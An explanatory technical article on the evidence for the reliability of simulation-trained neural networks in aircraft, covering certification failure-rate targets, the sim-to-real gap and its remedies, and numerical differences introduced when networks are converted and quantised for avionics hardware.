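# Neural networks trained in simulation and run on avionics hardware: the evidence for their reliability and its limits

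## What is claimed, and what aircraft certification asks for

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, which a computer sets by working through examples. Aviation companies want such networks for two kinds of job, according to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace. The first is work that conventional engineering cannot readily do, such as seeing in poor visibility. The second is work that a network can do more efficiently than an existing program. Some of these networks get most or all of their examples from a simulator. They then run on an avionics computer, which consists of the flight-approved processor inside the aircraft, its memory and any accelerator chip.

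Before anyone relies on a neural network trained in simulation to help fly an aircraft, its developer must persuade an aviation authority that the network will go wrong in service no more often than the aircraft's safety allows. This claim has three parts: the avionics computer must run the trained network correctly and in time (implementation), the network must meet its requirements in the simulator (performance), and the simulator results must hold in real flight (transfer).

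For example, a network might find the runway in images from a forward camera and pass the runway's position to the autopilot. Its developers would train it on computer-generated images of approaches to many airports. The figures that follow are illustrative.

Implementation can fail even when performance and transfer are sound, meaning the network does well in the simulator and the simulated images are close enough to real ones. Engineers might round the network's internal numbers from 32 bits to 8 to fit it onto the avionics computer, and for a distant runway only a few pixels wide, the rounding can shift the reported position sideways. Or the arithmetic might be right but finish a third of a second late, by which time an aircraft flying at 70 metres per second has moved 23 metres.

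A network can fail on performance even if the avionics computer reproduces it exactly and the simulator is faithful. For example, it might miss the runway in one out of 50 hazy dusk images when the requirement allows one in 1,000. Ordinary testing in the simulator will reveal this failure.

Transfer can fail even when the network runs exactly as trained and passes every simulated test. For example, it might report the taxiway instead of the runway because low sun on a wet runway creates glare that the simulator never produced. Engineers call the difference between a network's behaviour in the simulator and on the real aircraft the sim-to-real gap. Comparing the avionics computer with the workstation would not reveal the glare problem, so each link needs its own evidence.

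### How a network comes about, and where it runs

A network consists of layers. In each layer the computer multiplies the incoming numbers *x* by a table of weights *W*, adds a list of biases *b*, and applies a simple fixed function *f*, for example one that turns every negative number into zero:

*y* = *f*(*Wx* + *b*)

The result *y* goes into the next layer. In the runway case, the first *x* is the brightness of every pixel, and the last *y* might be the image coordinates of the runway's four corners.

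Training is the search for good weights. In the usual procedure, which Bello, Geißler and colleagues (2024), in *Towards certifiable AI in aviation*, describe, engineers split a data set into parts for training, validation and testing. The computer passes batches of training examples through the network and measures with a loss function *L* how far the outputs lie from the correct answers, the labels. It then calculates how much each weight *w* contributed to the error and moves that weight a small step the other way:

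*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

where *η* sets the size of the step. After each full pass through the training examples, the validation examples show whether the network is still improving on data outside the training set or has begun to memorise. The test examples give the final score. Networks that steer an aircraft often come from reinforcement learning instead, where the computer adjusts the weights according to a score for simulated manoeuvres.

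The network that training produces is called the trained model. Engineers freeze its weights, so it does not keep learning in flight, and convert it to run on the avionics computer. This fixed version is called the inference model, and running it on new inputs is called inference.

Collecting examples in flight is expensive, and nobody would deliberately fly some of the most useful ones, such as an engine failure just after take-off or another aircraft on a collision course. Rare combinations of weather and light might take years to encounter. A simulator produces all of these on demand. Its labels are also exact, because the software that draws the runway already holds its coordinates, whereas with a photograph a person has to mark the corners or an engineer has to reconstruct them from position data. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*,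 a NASA report by Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), mentions high-fidelity simulators as a way to augment collected data, which is a more modest use than replacing it. The larger the simulated share of the data, the more the claim depends on transfer from simulation to real flight.

Training typically happens on workstations or servers with powerful graphics processors. An avionics computer has less memory and processing power, and several functions often share it in fixed time slots. It also operates in harsher conditions. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) guidance on the safety of systems in large aeroplanes, lists vibration, heat from nearby equipment, variations in electrical power and electromagnetic emissions among the conditions inside the aircraft that designers must consider. A separate standard, DO-160, defines the environmental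 tests.

To fit a network into such a computer, engineers may prune it, which means removing connections that contribute little, or quantise it, which means storing its numbers with fewer bits. Bello and colleagues say a developer must justify the choice of these methods, since both can change how the network performs. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn of subtle differences between the training environment and the one on board. They say engineers can establish that the implemented network matches the trained one only after putting the software and hardware together, because checking the items separately is not enough.

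### Failure conditions and target rates

Rushby (2011) explains in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that authorities approve software only as part of a complete aircraft or engine, and that the analysis starts from the aircraft's functions. Engineers ask what would happen if a function stopped, gave wrong results or did something unintended. Stopping is often the least serious of these. For example, an autopilot can alert the crew if it receives no runway position, but it may follow a wrong position.

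The answer determines the class of the failure condition. For large aeroplanes, FAA guidance links each class to an average probability per flight hour, which is the predicted number of occurrences over the life of all aeroplanes of the type, divided by their total flying hours. The last column below gives the matching design assurance level (DAL), which is how rigorously the software must be developed.

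| Failure condition | Typical effect | Allowed probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | E |
| Minor | Slight reduction in safety margins | Order of 10⁻³ or less | D |
| Major | Significant reduction in safety margins, possible injuries | Order of 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Hazardous | Large reduction in safety margins, serious or fatal injury to a few people | Order of 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
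| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually loss of the aeroplane | Order of 10⁻⁹ or less | A |

The figure of 10⁻⁹ goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to aircraft systems, which gave 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. It later assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the budget equally among them, leaving 10⁻⁹ per hour for each. Rushby derives the same number from fleet hours. A fleet of 100 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulates about 10⁷ hours, and for none of 100 catastrophic conditions to occur in that time, the rate of each must stay near 10⁻⁹ per hour. Both derivations are rough, and today's fleets are far larger. The target is still severe, because a billion hours is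 about 114,000 years of continuous flight, far beyond any test programme.

For physical parts, engineers reach such numbers by combining the failure probabilities of individual parts. In one of the FAA's examples, a component fails at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, but the failure is catastrophic only if a second part has already failed unnoticed. The probability of that is one in 1,000, so the rate of catastrophic failure is 10⁻⁹ per hour. This multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. The rules also require that no single failure be catastrophic, however improbable.

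### Software has an assurance level and no failure rate

Hardware parts wear out at rates that engineers can measure. Software fails instead because of mistakes in the requirements, the design or the code. Every copy contains the same mistakes, so running three identical copies offers no protection against them. The FAA restricts its probability figures to contributors that are "statistically controllable". Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C*, a guide from a vendor of software verification tools, says there is "no agreed way" to calculate a failure rate for design errors.

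Development assurance is used in place of the missing number. It consists of planned activities by which a developer shows that errors have been found and corrected. The FAA accepts it for complex systems because testing every possible state would be impossible or impractical. Under ARP4754B, which covers the aircraft and its systems, engineers identify functions and hazards, write requirements and assign them to lower levels of the design. DO-178C covers software, and DO-254 covers complex electronic hardware. For the runway finder, ARP4754B would apply to deciding how serious a wrong position is, DO-178C to the program that runs the network, and DO-254 to a custom chip that speeds up the network.

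A higher DAL means more of this work. Rushby counts 66 objectives at Level A, 65 at B, 57 at C and 28 at D in DO-178B, the 1992 edition of the software standard. People outside the development team must carry out some of them. None of this work produces a probability. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), which sets out the sections of the current edition, lists software reliability models only among the alternative methods.

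Rushby calls this a conundrum. The failure conditions come with tolerable rates, the software objectives are all about correctness, and it is not obvious why more evidence of correctness should mean fewer failures per hour. The answer he favours, which he credits to earlier work by other researchers, runs through the idea of perfection. Perfect software never causes a safety failure, however long it runs. Nobody can be certain that a program is perfect, but more assurance work can raise the probability that it is. Since a perfect program contributes nothing to the risk,

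P(failure) = P(imperfect) × P(failure, given that it is imperfect)

and a higher DAL works by shrinking P(imperfect). The practical support for the system is its record. Rushby could write that nobody had ascribed a crash in passenger service to software error, though that was before the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents of 2018 and 2019, in which flight-control software acted on a faulty sensor reading.

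### Why error statistics fit badly

A learned function does not fit this reasoning, because its developers never expect it to be perfect. They choose weights that make the average error small and then report the error that remains. If a runway finder succeeds on 99.5 per cent of its test images, P(imperfect) is 1 unless the system around it makes every remaining miss harmless. The safety argument then depends entirely on the other factor, the probability that an imperfect function fails, which developers of conventional software have not had to supply.

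The 99.5 per cent does not give that number either. At ten images a second, a camera delivers 36,000 images an hour, so one miss in 200 makes 180 misses an hour. Nearly all of them would be harmless, since an autopilot can bridge a gap of a tenth of a second. The danger is a long run of misses close to the ground. If misses were independent, the probability of 20 in a row would be about 10⁻⁴⁶. But consecutive images show almost the same scene, so glare that causes a miss in one will probably cause misses in the next 19. The real rate of long runs depends on how the misses cluster, which an average does not measure. Agogino and colleagues make the general point that a network's performance measures do not readily relate to safety objectives.

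The average also depends on which images are in the test set. Nobody knows the exact mix of inputs that a network will receive in service, so developers use the test data as a surrogate for it, as Agogino and colleagues explain. If low sun is more common in service than in the test set, the error rate changes even though the network has not. A simulated test set is a less direct surrogate because its images also stand in for real ones.

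Learning theory offers some help here. Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, a survey from Airbus and the University of Toulouse, describe bounds of the form

Pr(|*r* − *r̂*| ≤ *ε*) ≥ 1 − *δ*

where *r* is the true average error, *r̂* the error measured on a sample, *ε* a margin that depends on the sample size and the complexity of the model, and *δ* the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. Such a bound can show that a good score was not luck. It still concerns an average, and in its standard form it assumes that inputs in service come from the same distribution as the sample. For a network trained in simulation, that assumption is the transfer link itself.

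### What tracing and coverage can show

Conventional software assurance relies on two checks that are much less effective for a neural network. One is tracing, in which the developer links every requirement to the code that implements it, and every line of code back to a requirement, to make sure that nothing is missing or unnecessary.

Vidot and colleagues use the runway example to show where this fails. Nobody can write down every way a runway may look, given all the variations in weather, light and camera, so developers collect images instead, perhaps millions, and assume that the data will complete the requirement. They can write down the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the network is meant to work, but they must then show that the images represent it. The program that executes the network can still be traced to requirements, since "multiply *W* by *x*" is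 a requirement and some loop implements it. The weights determine what the network does, but they can't be traced this way because no individual weight corresponds to any requirement about runways.

The other check is structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage, meaning the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For a rule that sounds a warning if the aircraft is low and the landing gear is up, three tests suffice: low with the gear up, low with the gear down, and high with the gear up. Rushby points out that this check has purposes beyond thorough testing. Because the tests must come from the requirements, full coverage is possible only if the requirements are about as detailed as the code. The check also reveals code that no requirements-based test can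 reach, which might run one day and do something unintended.

A network has hardly any decisions of this kind, because its program repeats the same multiplications and additions for every image. Every input therefore exercises all the neurons to some degree, and Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single test case can reach 100 per cent coverage. Replacing the trained weights with random numbers would not change that result, so coverage does not show whether the network can find runways. It can still catch a fault in the surrounding program, which is useful for the implementation link.

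The loss matters most for unintended behaviour. In ordinary code, a reviewer can usually find and delete the lines that produce an unwanted function, but in a network the function has no separate location. Vidot and colleagues conclude that training may introduce unexpected behaviour, for instance after mislabelled data, that the usual activities can neither measure nor prevent. Authorities in Europe and the United States accept that the existing standards leave this gap and have begun to ask developers for further evidence about the data and the finished network's behaviour.

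## How networks are trained in simulation and where the gap to reality arises

When developers train a network on data from a simulator, the extra evidence they need depends on how they used the simulator. They may render images to train a vision network, compute a table of values or run an algorithm and train a network to reproduce the results, or train a network by having it fly a simulated aircraft.

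### Learning from rendered images

Supervised learning means training on labelled examples. In *LARD*, Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023) describe how they built a public collection of labelled runway images. They first defined a cone of positions from which a landing aircraft might see the runway. The cone extends from 3 to 0.08 nautical miles before the aiming point, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and up to 4 degrees to either side. A program then picked random positions in the cone and passed them to Google Earth Studio, which uses satellite imagery to draw the view from any point.

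A second program computed the labels. It converted the map coordinates of the runway's four corners into metres relative to the camera, and then into pixels. A point *X* metres to the right of the camera's line of sight, *Y* metres below it and *Z* metres ahead appears at

*u* = *c*ₓ + *f* · *X*/*Z*,  *v* = *c*ᵧ + *f* · *Y*/*Z*

where (*c*ₓ, *c*ᵧ) is the centre of the image and *f* is the focal length in pixels. Someone has to locate each runway's corners once, and after that every new image of the runway gets its label for free. Ducoffe and colleagues made 14,433 training images of 32 runways this way. They also labelled 103 frames from real landing videos by hand, for testing.

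Such labels are only as accurate as the runway coordinates used to compute them. In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) generated images of the same approaches with three map services and two flight simulators. They found that a runway's position could differ by a few metres between sources, so they had to correct the coordinates separately for each one. Their images cover 60 degrees with 1,024 pixels, so *f* is about 887. A 5-metre error in the position of a runway corner therefore shifts its label by less than a pixel from 6 kilometres away, but by 16 pixels from 280 metres.

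### Copying a table or an algorithm

When an existing function *g* gives good answers but takes too much memory or time on the avionics computer, engineers can train a surrogate network *N* to reproduce it. They compute *g*(*x*) for many inputs *x*, adjust the weights to make the average of (*N*(*x*) − *g*(*x*))² small, and compare *N* with *g* on inputs not used in training.

Here engineers use simulation earlier, when they compute *g*. For example, a collision-avoidance table might list the best advice to the pilot for each combination of distance, heading and speed of two aircraft. To fill it in, engineers need a model of how both aircraft move and how quickly a pilot reacts. The network inherits any mistakes in that model and adds its own errors in approximating the table. But because *g* gives the value the network should reproduce for every input, engineers can check the network on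 any input they choose, which they can't do when the inputs are photographs of runways.

Networks prepared on the ground have been used in flight control for a fairly long time. Emami, Castaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control*, describe a programme in which NASA and Boeing flew a modified F-15B fighter from 1999. In its first flights, pre-configured networks estimated the aircraft's stability and control derivatives, the numbers that relate its motion and control deflections to the resulting forces and moments.

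### Practising in a flight-dynamics model

In reinforcement learning, the network that maps observations to control commands is called a policy, and its score comes from a reward function that rates the simulated result of each command. In *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs*, Bøhn, Coates and colleagues (2021) trained a policy to hold the roll and pitch angles of a small flying-wing drone. Their simulator solved the drone's equations of motion, using aerodynamic values that came mainly from wind-tunnel experiments.

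At each step the policy received the last ten sets of measurements, including rotation rates, airspeed, attitude errors and its own previous commands. It returned a deflection for each of the two control surfaces. The simulator advanced the drone by one step and the program calculated the reward

*R* = 0.5·[roll error ≤ 3°] + 0.5·[pitch error ≤ 3°] + 0.167·[roll rate ≤ 4.3°/s] + 0.167·[pitch rate ≤ 4.3°/s]

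where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm adjusted the weights to raise the expected sum of rewards over an episode, with later rewards counting slightly less. Three minutes' worth of simulated flight was enough to produce a policy fit to fly.

The policy's commands determine which states it reaches, so the training data change as it improves. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, therefore treat the simulator as the data set a developer has to justify. The simulator must reproduce the real dynamics, cover the whole operating environment, and give the policy inputs that resemble those on the deployed system. The training plan must also return the policy to important states often enough.

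### Sources of the gap

A simulator can fail to meet these demands in several ways. Each can contribute to the sim-to-real gap, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs Using Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) calls the reality gap.

**Aerodynamics and actuators.** In *How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless*, Gräfe, Scherer and colleagues (2026) measured how long a simulation of a 44-gram quadcopter stays close to the real one. They recorded the motor commands from a real flight and replayed them in a simulation that started from the same state. The two agreed for about 200 milliseconds and then drifted apart. Likely reasons include small errors in the centre of gravity and missing aerodynamic effects, such as the change in a propeller's thrust as the drone moves. Actuators also add lag, since a motor needs time to speed up or slow down. *AirDreamer* (2026)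 warns that a policy trained on one fixed simulator may fail when the real drone responds differently.

Airflow around a fixed-wing aircraft is hard to model beyond the stall. Van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026), in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, left it out of the simulation for their camera-guided drone and penalised high angles of attack during training. This penalty keeps the policy away from the stall but teaches it little about recovering from a real one.

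**Sensor noise and optics.** Real sensor errors tend to persist, unlike the independent random noise that is easy to add to simulated measurements. Van Hamersveld and colleagues noticed that a detector may draw its box around another aircraft's fuselage and miss the wings for many frames, and that missed detections come in clusters. Over 50 frames, a filter reduces independent errors by a factor of about seven but does not reduce an error that lasts for all 50. The optics also cause errors. *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that in outdoor tests, depth measurements beyond 20 metres varied widely near the edges of objects, and that blurring the simulated images came closest to reproducing this.

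A simulator can give the policy measurements without delay, whereas a real camera image is already out of date by the time the detector has processed it. If the software combines that image with the aircraft's current attitude, any rotation in between looks like a change in the target's direction. For an aircraft turning at 30 degrees per second, a delay of 0.1 seconds would shift the runway's apparent bearing by 3 degrees. Bøhn and colleagues found that training with a substantial delay between command and response was crucial for their policy to work on the real drone. Irregular sampling can cause similar problems, for example when a busy processor skips a measurement that always arrived on time in training.

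Simulations can omit weather and traffic that an aircraft may meet in flight. The map services that Bougacha and colleagues used cannot draw clouds or changing weather and have limited support for night scenes. To keep their five image sources comparable, they restricted the whole collection to good conditions, even though the two flight simulators could have produced worse ones. Scores on these images therefore don't measure performance in fog. Similarly, a collision-avoidance table that assumes the other aircraft flies straight or turns gently could give poor advice when that aircraft is a glider circling in rising air or a drone that stops abruptly.

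A policy trained only on a simulated intact aircraft has not been trained to handle faults such as a jammed elevator. Emami and colleagues report that in NASA's later F-15B flights, from 2006 to 2008, adding a network improved pitch control with structural damage. With control-surface faults, the results ranged from a slight improvement in pitch rate to occasional roll oscillations in which the pilot's corrections added to the motion. Those networks kept learning in flight, so these results are only indirect evidence about networks with frozen weights.

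Training searches an enormous number of possible policies for one with a high simulated score. A strong search will find some that score well because they fly well and others that score well because they rely on something the simulator gets wrong. For instance, abrupt commands can be optimal for a drone with idealised dynamics, but *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* reports that they strain the rotors and weaken control on real hardware. A simulator whose errors average out to zero over all policies can therefore still overestimate how well the selected policy will perform. Image networks can similarly come to depend on the textures of one particular simulator.

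### A worst-case bound

With some assumptions, one can calculate how much all these differences could matter. Let the same policy fly both the simulated and the real aircraft from the same starting state. For any state and command, the simulator gives a probability distribution *P* over the next state, and reality gives another, *Q*. The total variation distance between them is the largest disagreement about the probability of any event *A*:

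TV(*P*, *Q*) = max over *A* of |*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)|

Suppose that this distance is at most *δ* for every state and command. A standard result, listed in *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026), is that one can draw the two next states jointly so that they differ with a probability of exactly TV(*P*, *Q*). So imagine the two flights side by side. While they are in the same state, the policy gives them the same command, and they separate at the next step with a probability of at most *δ*. The probability that they have never separated after *T* steps is therefore at least (1 − *δ*)ᵀ. Flights that never separate either both fail or both succeed, which gives

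|*P*(failure in reality) − *P*(failure in the simulator)| ≤ 1 − (1 − *δ*)ᵀ ≤ *Tδ*

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, obtain the same factor of 1 − *δ* per step by tracking how much the two state distributions overlap, and show with a two-state example that the worst case can occur. In terms of failures, if a simulated aircraft never fails and a real one fails with probability *δ* at each step, their probabilities of having failed within *T* steps differ by exactly 1 − (1 − *δ*)ᵀ. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from this result that progress has to come from better ways of fitting the simulator, since better mathematics cannot tighten the bound.

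Take a ten-minute approach on which the policy acts 20 times a second. The number of steps is *T* = 600 × 20 = 12,000. To keep the difference in failure probability below 10⁻⁵ for the approach, *δ* must be no more than

10⁻⁵ / 12,000 ≈ 8 × 10⁻¹⁰

and for a difference below 10⁻⁹ it must be about 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. Counting in longer steps would not solve the problem. With one step per second *T* falls to 600, but the simulator and the aircraft then have 20 times as long to diverge within each step.

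A *δ* this small is sufficient for safe transfer but far from necessary, because the derivation counts every difference between simulation and reality as a possible failure. Suppose the simulator predicts that a gust will move the aircraft exactly 10.0 centimetres, and the real aircraft moves exactly 10.1. The simulated and real distributions have no outcome in common, so their total variation distance is 1, the maximum, and the bound becomes useless. Yet the policy can measure its new position and correct the extra millimetre. This feedback explains how the quadcopter policies that Gräfe and colleagues trained could hover steadily in reality, even though the simulation matched the recorded flights for only a fifth of a second.

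Nobody could measure *δ* finely enough anyway. Engineers might start with one probability, such as the chance that the aircraft drifts left in the next step from a particular state. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the frequency measured over *K* independent trials differs from the true probability by more than *ε* is at most 2·exp(−2*Kε*²). For *ε* = 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ and a 5 per cent chance of error, *K* is about 3 × 10¹⁸, which would take more than four billion years at 20 trials a second. No other method could do much better if the true probability is near one half. The engineers would then have to repeat the measurement for every other event and state, although an aircraft never returns to exactly the same state. Developers therefore test the outcome directly, partly by repeating real flights in the simulator, and use other methods to make the gap smaller or less harmful.

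### System identification

The most direct remedy is system identification, which means measuring the aircraft and putting the results into the simulator. Gräfe and colleagues did this in three experiments. They recorded motor speeds in flight with an infrared sensor under the propeller and found that the motors responded with a time constant of 50 milliseconds. They mounted the quadcopter on a scale and a rotating arm to measure thrust and torque. They also made the quadcopter spin briefly in flight and adjusted its simulated moments of inertia by hand until the simulated rotation matched the recording.

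Van Hamersveld and colleagues estimated their fixed-wing drone's aerodynamic coefficients from three flights using least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared prediction errors. They calculated the drone's inertia from a rough geometric model that treated the fuselage as a block and the wing as a flat plate.

This approach assumes that the equations have the right form and that the aircraft in service has the same properties as the one on the test stand. Gräfe and colleagues left out aerodynamic forces because their results suggested that the model did not need them for low-speed flight, up to about 3 metres per second. At high speed, adjusting the mass or motor constants cannot compensate for that omission. They also note that the moments of inertia change with whatever the drone carries, so the operator has to identify them again after adding equipment.

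### Domain randomisation

Instead of settling on one best simulator, developers can train a network in many slightly different ones. In domain randomisation the program draws new values *ξ* for uncertain properties from a distribution *p*, often at the start of each episode, and searches for the policy *π* with the best average return *G*:

maximise over *π*: E[*G*(*π*, *ξ*)], with *ξ* drawn from *p*

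This does not reduce the *δ* of any single simulator, but it favours policies that still work when the aircraft is a little heavier or slower to respond than expected. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives differences between individual drones as one reason for randomising even with an accurate model. *Reactive Aerobatic Flight via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deals with delay separately, by averaging the network's commands over 80 milliseconds before they reach the simulated drone.

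| Work | Properties that vary in training |
|---|---|
| *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing* | Thrust, torque, drag and inertia ±10%; mass ±5%; actuation delay up to 40 ms |
| Gräfe and colleagues | Mass ±10%; inertia, motor response, thrust and torque ±20%; centre of gravity ±1 cm |
| *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight* | Mass and inertia ±10%; noise on position readings and movements; image blur |
| *Reactive Aerobatic Flight* | Drag coefficients; thrust and rotation commands ±20% |

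Gräfe and colleagues also measured what randomisation contributes. They trained hover policies with different amounts of it and flew them on the real quadcopter. The average distance from the target was 285 millimetres with no randomisation, 100 with half the ranges in the table, 43 with the full ranges and 71 with one and a half times the ranges. With a conventional controller supplied with the drone, it was 28 millimetres. Most of the error without randomisation was vertical, which the researchers attribute to small mismatches in mass and thrust. Too much randomisation made the policy conservative, to allow for variations that the real drone did not have, and made its motor commands less smooth. The test covered a few seconds of hovering by one type of drone, so the best range for another aircraft could be quite different.

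*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) gives a guarantee for a finite set of simulators that assumes the real system is one of them. A developer can account for uncertainty in an aircraft's drag coefficient by varying it across simulators, but if the drag formula itself is wrong, every simulator in the set has the same error.

### Fine-tuning on real data

Developers can also continue training with real images or flights, which corrects errors that nobody thought to model if the real data contain them. Imrie and colleagues therefore require the same accuracy, coverage, relevance and balance of data from the physical system. Real labels are not always better than simulated ones. In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) computed their real labels from satellite positions of the aircraft and runway, and they mention miscalibration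 and clouds as sources of error.

One study mixed real and simulated images from the start, an approach closely related to fine-tuning. Adding 1,000 real images to 10,000 simulated ones raised the detection score on real daytime images from 59.0 to 65.3 out of 100. In fine-tuning, the real images come only at the end, and if they all show clear days, the network may lose some of what it learned from simulated nights. Fine-tuning also produces a new trained model, so the developer has to repeat the earlier tests.

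### Hardware-in-the-loop runs

In a hardware-in-the-loop run, engineers connect real equipment to the simulator. They might install the network on the actual avionics computer, feed it simulated camera images through the real interfaces and send its commands back to the simulated aircraft. They can also add real servos or sensors. These runs reveal late outputs, lost messages and rounding errors that would not appear on a workstation. They do not reveal errors in the parts of the aircraft that are still simulated, such as a wrong drag formula.

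Hardware-in-the-loop experiments can also show which precautions matter. *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies* (2026) uses them to compare policies for flying drones through narrow gaps, trained with and without three kinds of randomisation: random forces, variation in the drone's response to commands, and variation in the control delay parameters. Varying the delay parameters made no significant difference when the other two were in use, because the delay was short enough for the control system to correct its effects within the next few cycles. This is consistent with the finding of Bøhn and colleagues that delay was crucial for their fixed-wing drone. They tested whether training should include a substantial delay at all, while the gap-flying experiments tested whether to vary a delay that had already been calibrated.

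## Whether the network on board computes what the trained network computed

Hardware-in-the-loop runs can show that the network gives different outputs on the avionics computer and the workstation. To explain the difference, engineers have to look at how the trained model was converted into the inference model, because several programs rewrite it during conversion and some of them change what it computes.

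### From trained model to machine code

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the flight-software company Daedalean, distinguishes a network's abstract function from its implementation. The abstract function is a list of mathematical operations and weights that completely define its result. An implementation's result also depends on how the software carries out each operation and stores the numbers, and on what the processor does with them.

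The first step is to export the trained network. The training software removes the parts used only for training, such as the calculation of gradients, and switches some layers to their in-flight behaviour. For example, dropout layers disable random neurons during training but must not do so in flight. If the export left dropout on, the network could give a different output each time it processed the same image.

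The training software then saves the network in a neutral file format, and another program reads the file and substitutes its own version of each operation. Cima and colleagues warn that the two versions may not match. For example, a convolution slides a small table of weights across an image, and the two versions may treat the edges of the image differently, use different default values for a parameter or require different input encodings. If the network trained on brightness values from 0 to 1 and the camera software supplies 0 to 255, nearly every answer will be wrong, and a few test images will reveal the problem. A mismatch at the edges is easier to miss, especially if every test image has the runway in the middle.

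Graph optimisation comes next and rearranges the operations so that the network runs faster. Constant folding calculates fixed expressions in advance, so 20 × 3 × 2 becomes 120. Operator fusion merges neighbouring operations so that the computer doesn't have to store the results in between. Such rewrites can change the rounding, so when Cima and colleagues suggest that it may be easy to prove that they leave the model unchanged, this is true only of the abstract function. Suppose a layer computes *a* = *Wx* + *b* and the next one rescales the result to *γ*(*a* − *μ*)/*σ* + *β*. An optimiser can replace both with a single layer that has weights *γW*/*σ* and bias *γ*(*b* − *μ*)/*σ* + *β*. The two forms are algebraically identical, but the computer rounds the new weights, so the results usually differ in the last few digits.

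Quantisation deliberately changes the function the network computes by replacing most of the numbers with small integers. A code generator then turns the network into source code, or into instructions for an accelerator chip, and fixes the order of the calculations. Finally, a compiler translates source code into machine code. It may combine a multiplication and an addition into one instruction that rounds once instead of twice, and some compiler settings let it reorder additions.

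### Rounding and the order of additions

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, which is about seven decimal digits. Around 100 million, the numbers that this format can represent are 8 apart. The order of a sum can therefore change its result:

(10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 1

10⁸ + (−10⁸ + 1) = 0

In the second line, the bracket should come to −99,999,999. The nearest number available is −10⁸, so the 1 disappears.

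Sums inside a network are rarely this extreme. A neuron typically adds up *n* products of weights and inputs, and a standard result limits the rounding error, whatever the order, to about

*n* · *u* · Σ|*wᵢxᵢ*|, where *u* = 2⁻²⁴ ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁸

For 1,000 products whose sizes add up to 10, the rounding error is at most 0.0006. It is usually much smaller because many rounding errors cancel. The order of addition varies between computers because modern processors add several numbers at once. A processor with 256-bit registers can keep eight running totals of 32-bit numbers and combine them at the end, while one with 512-bit registers can keep sixteen.

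### Eight-bit integers

Quantisation causes much larger errors. It represents a number *x* by an integer *q*:

*x* ≈ *s*(*q* − *z*)

where *s* is the size of one step and *z* is the integer that stands for zero. Rounding to the nearest step gives an error of at most *s*/2, provided *x* lies within the range that the integers cover.

With 8 bits, *q* runs from 0 to 255. To cover the range from −1 to 1, the step is *s* = 2/255 ≈ 0.0078, so the error within that range is at most 0.0039. With *z* = 128, a weight of 0.3 is 38.25 steps above zero, so it becomes *q* = 166, which stands for 0.298. A value of 1.5 lies outside the range and becomes *q* = 255, or 0.996, so its error is about 0.5. Engineers often choose the range for a layer's values from sample data. If those samples contain no bright glare, an image with glare in service may produce values outside the range.

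The errors add up. Suppose a neuron has 100 inputs, each equal to 1, and every weight is wrong by up to 0.0039. If all the errors have the same sign, the sum can be wrong by up to 0.39. If they are independent and spread evenly over that range, a typical error is about 0.02. Developers accept these errors because the avionics computer may have little or no support for floating-point arithmetic, or may run much faster with integers. Cima and colleagues note that most such optimisations reduce accuracy less when developers apply them during training or with extra training steps, so that the weights can adapt.

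### When a small error changes a decision

A tiny numerical error usually changes a position or control deflection only slightly, but when a network chooses between options, the same error may have no effect or may reverse the choice. If conversion changes no score by more than *e*, the winner's lead over the runner-up shrinks by at most 2*e*, so the choice cannot change if the original lead exceeded 2*e*. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) describes the same pattern in medical imaging networks, where numerical differences become visible only when they change the leading answer.

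*Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, 2023) compares the outputs of a clothing-recognition network on different processors. For one image, all three processors returned "shirt", but the confidence was 0.98742348 on the two Intel processors and 0.98742346 on the AMD processor. For another, the label also differed, with the Intel processors returning "shirt" with a confidence of 0.50000011 and the AMD processor returning "coat" with 0.49999996.

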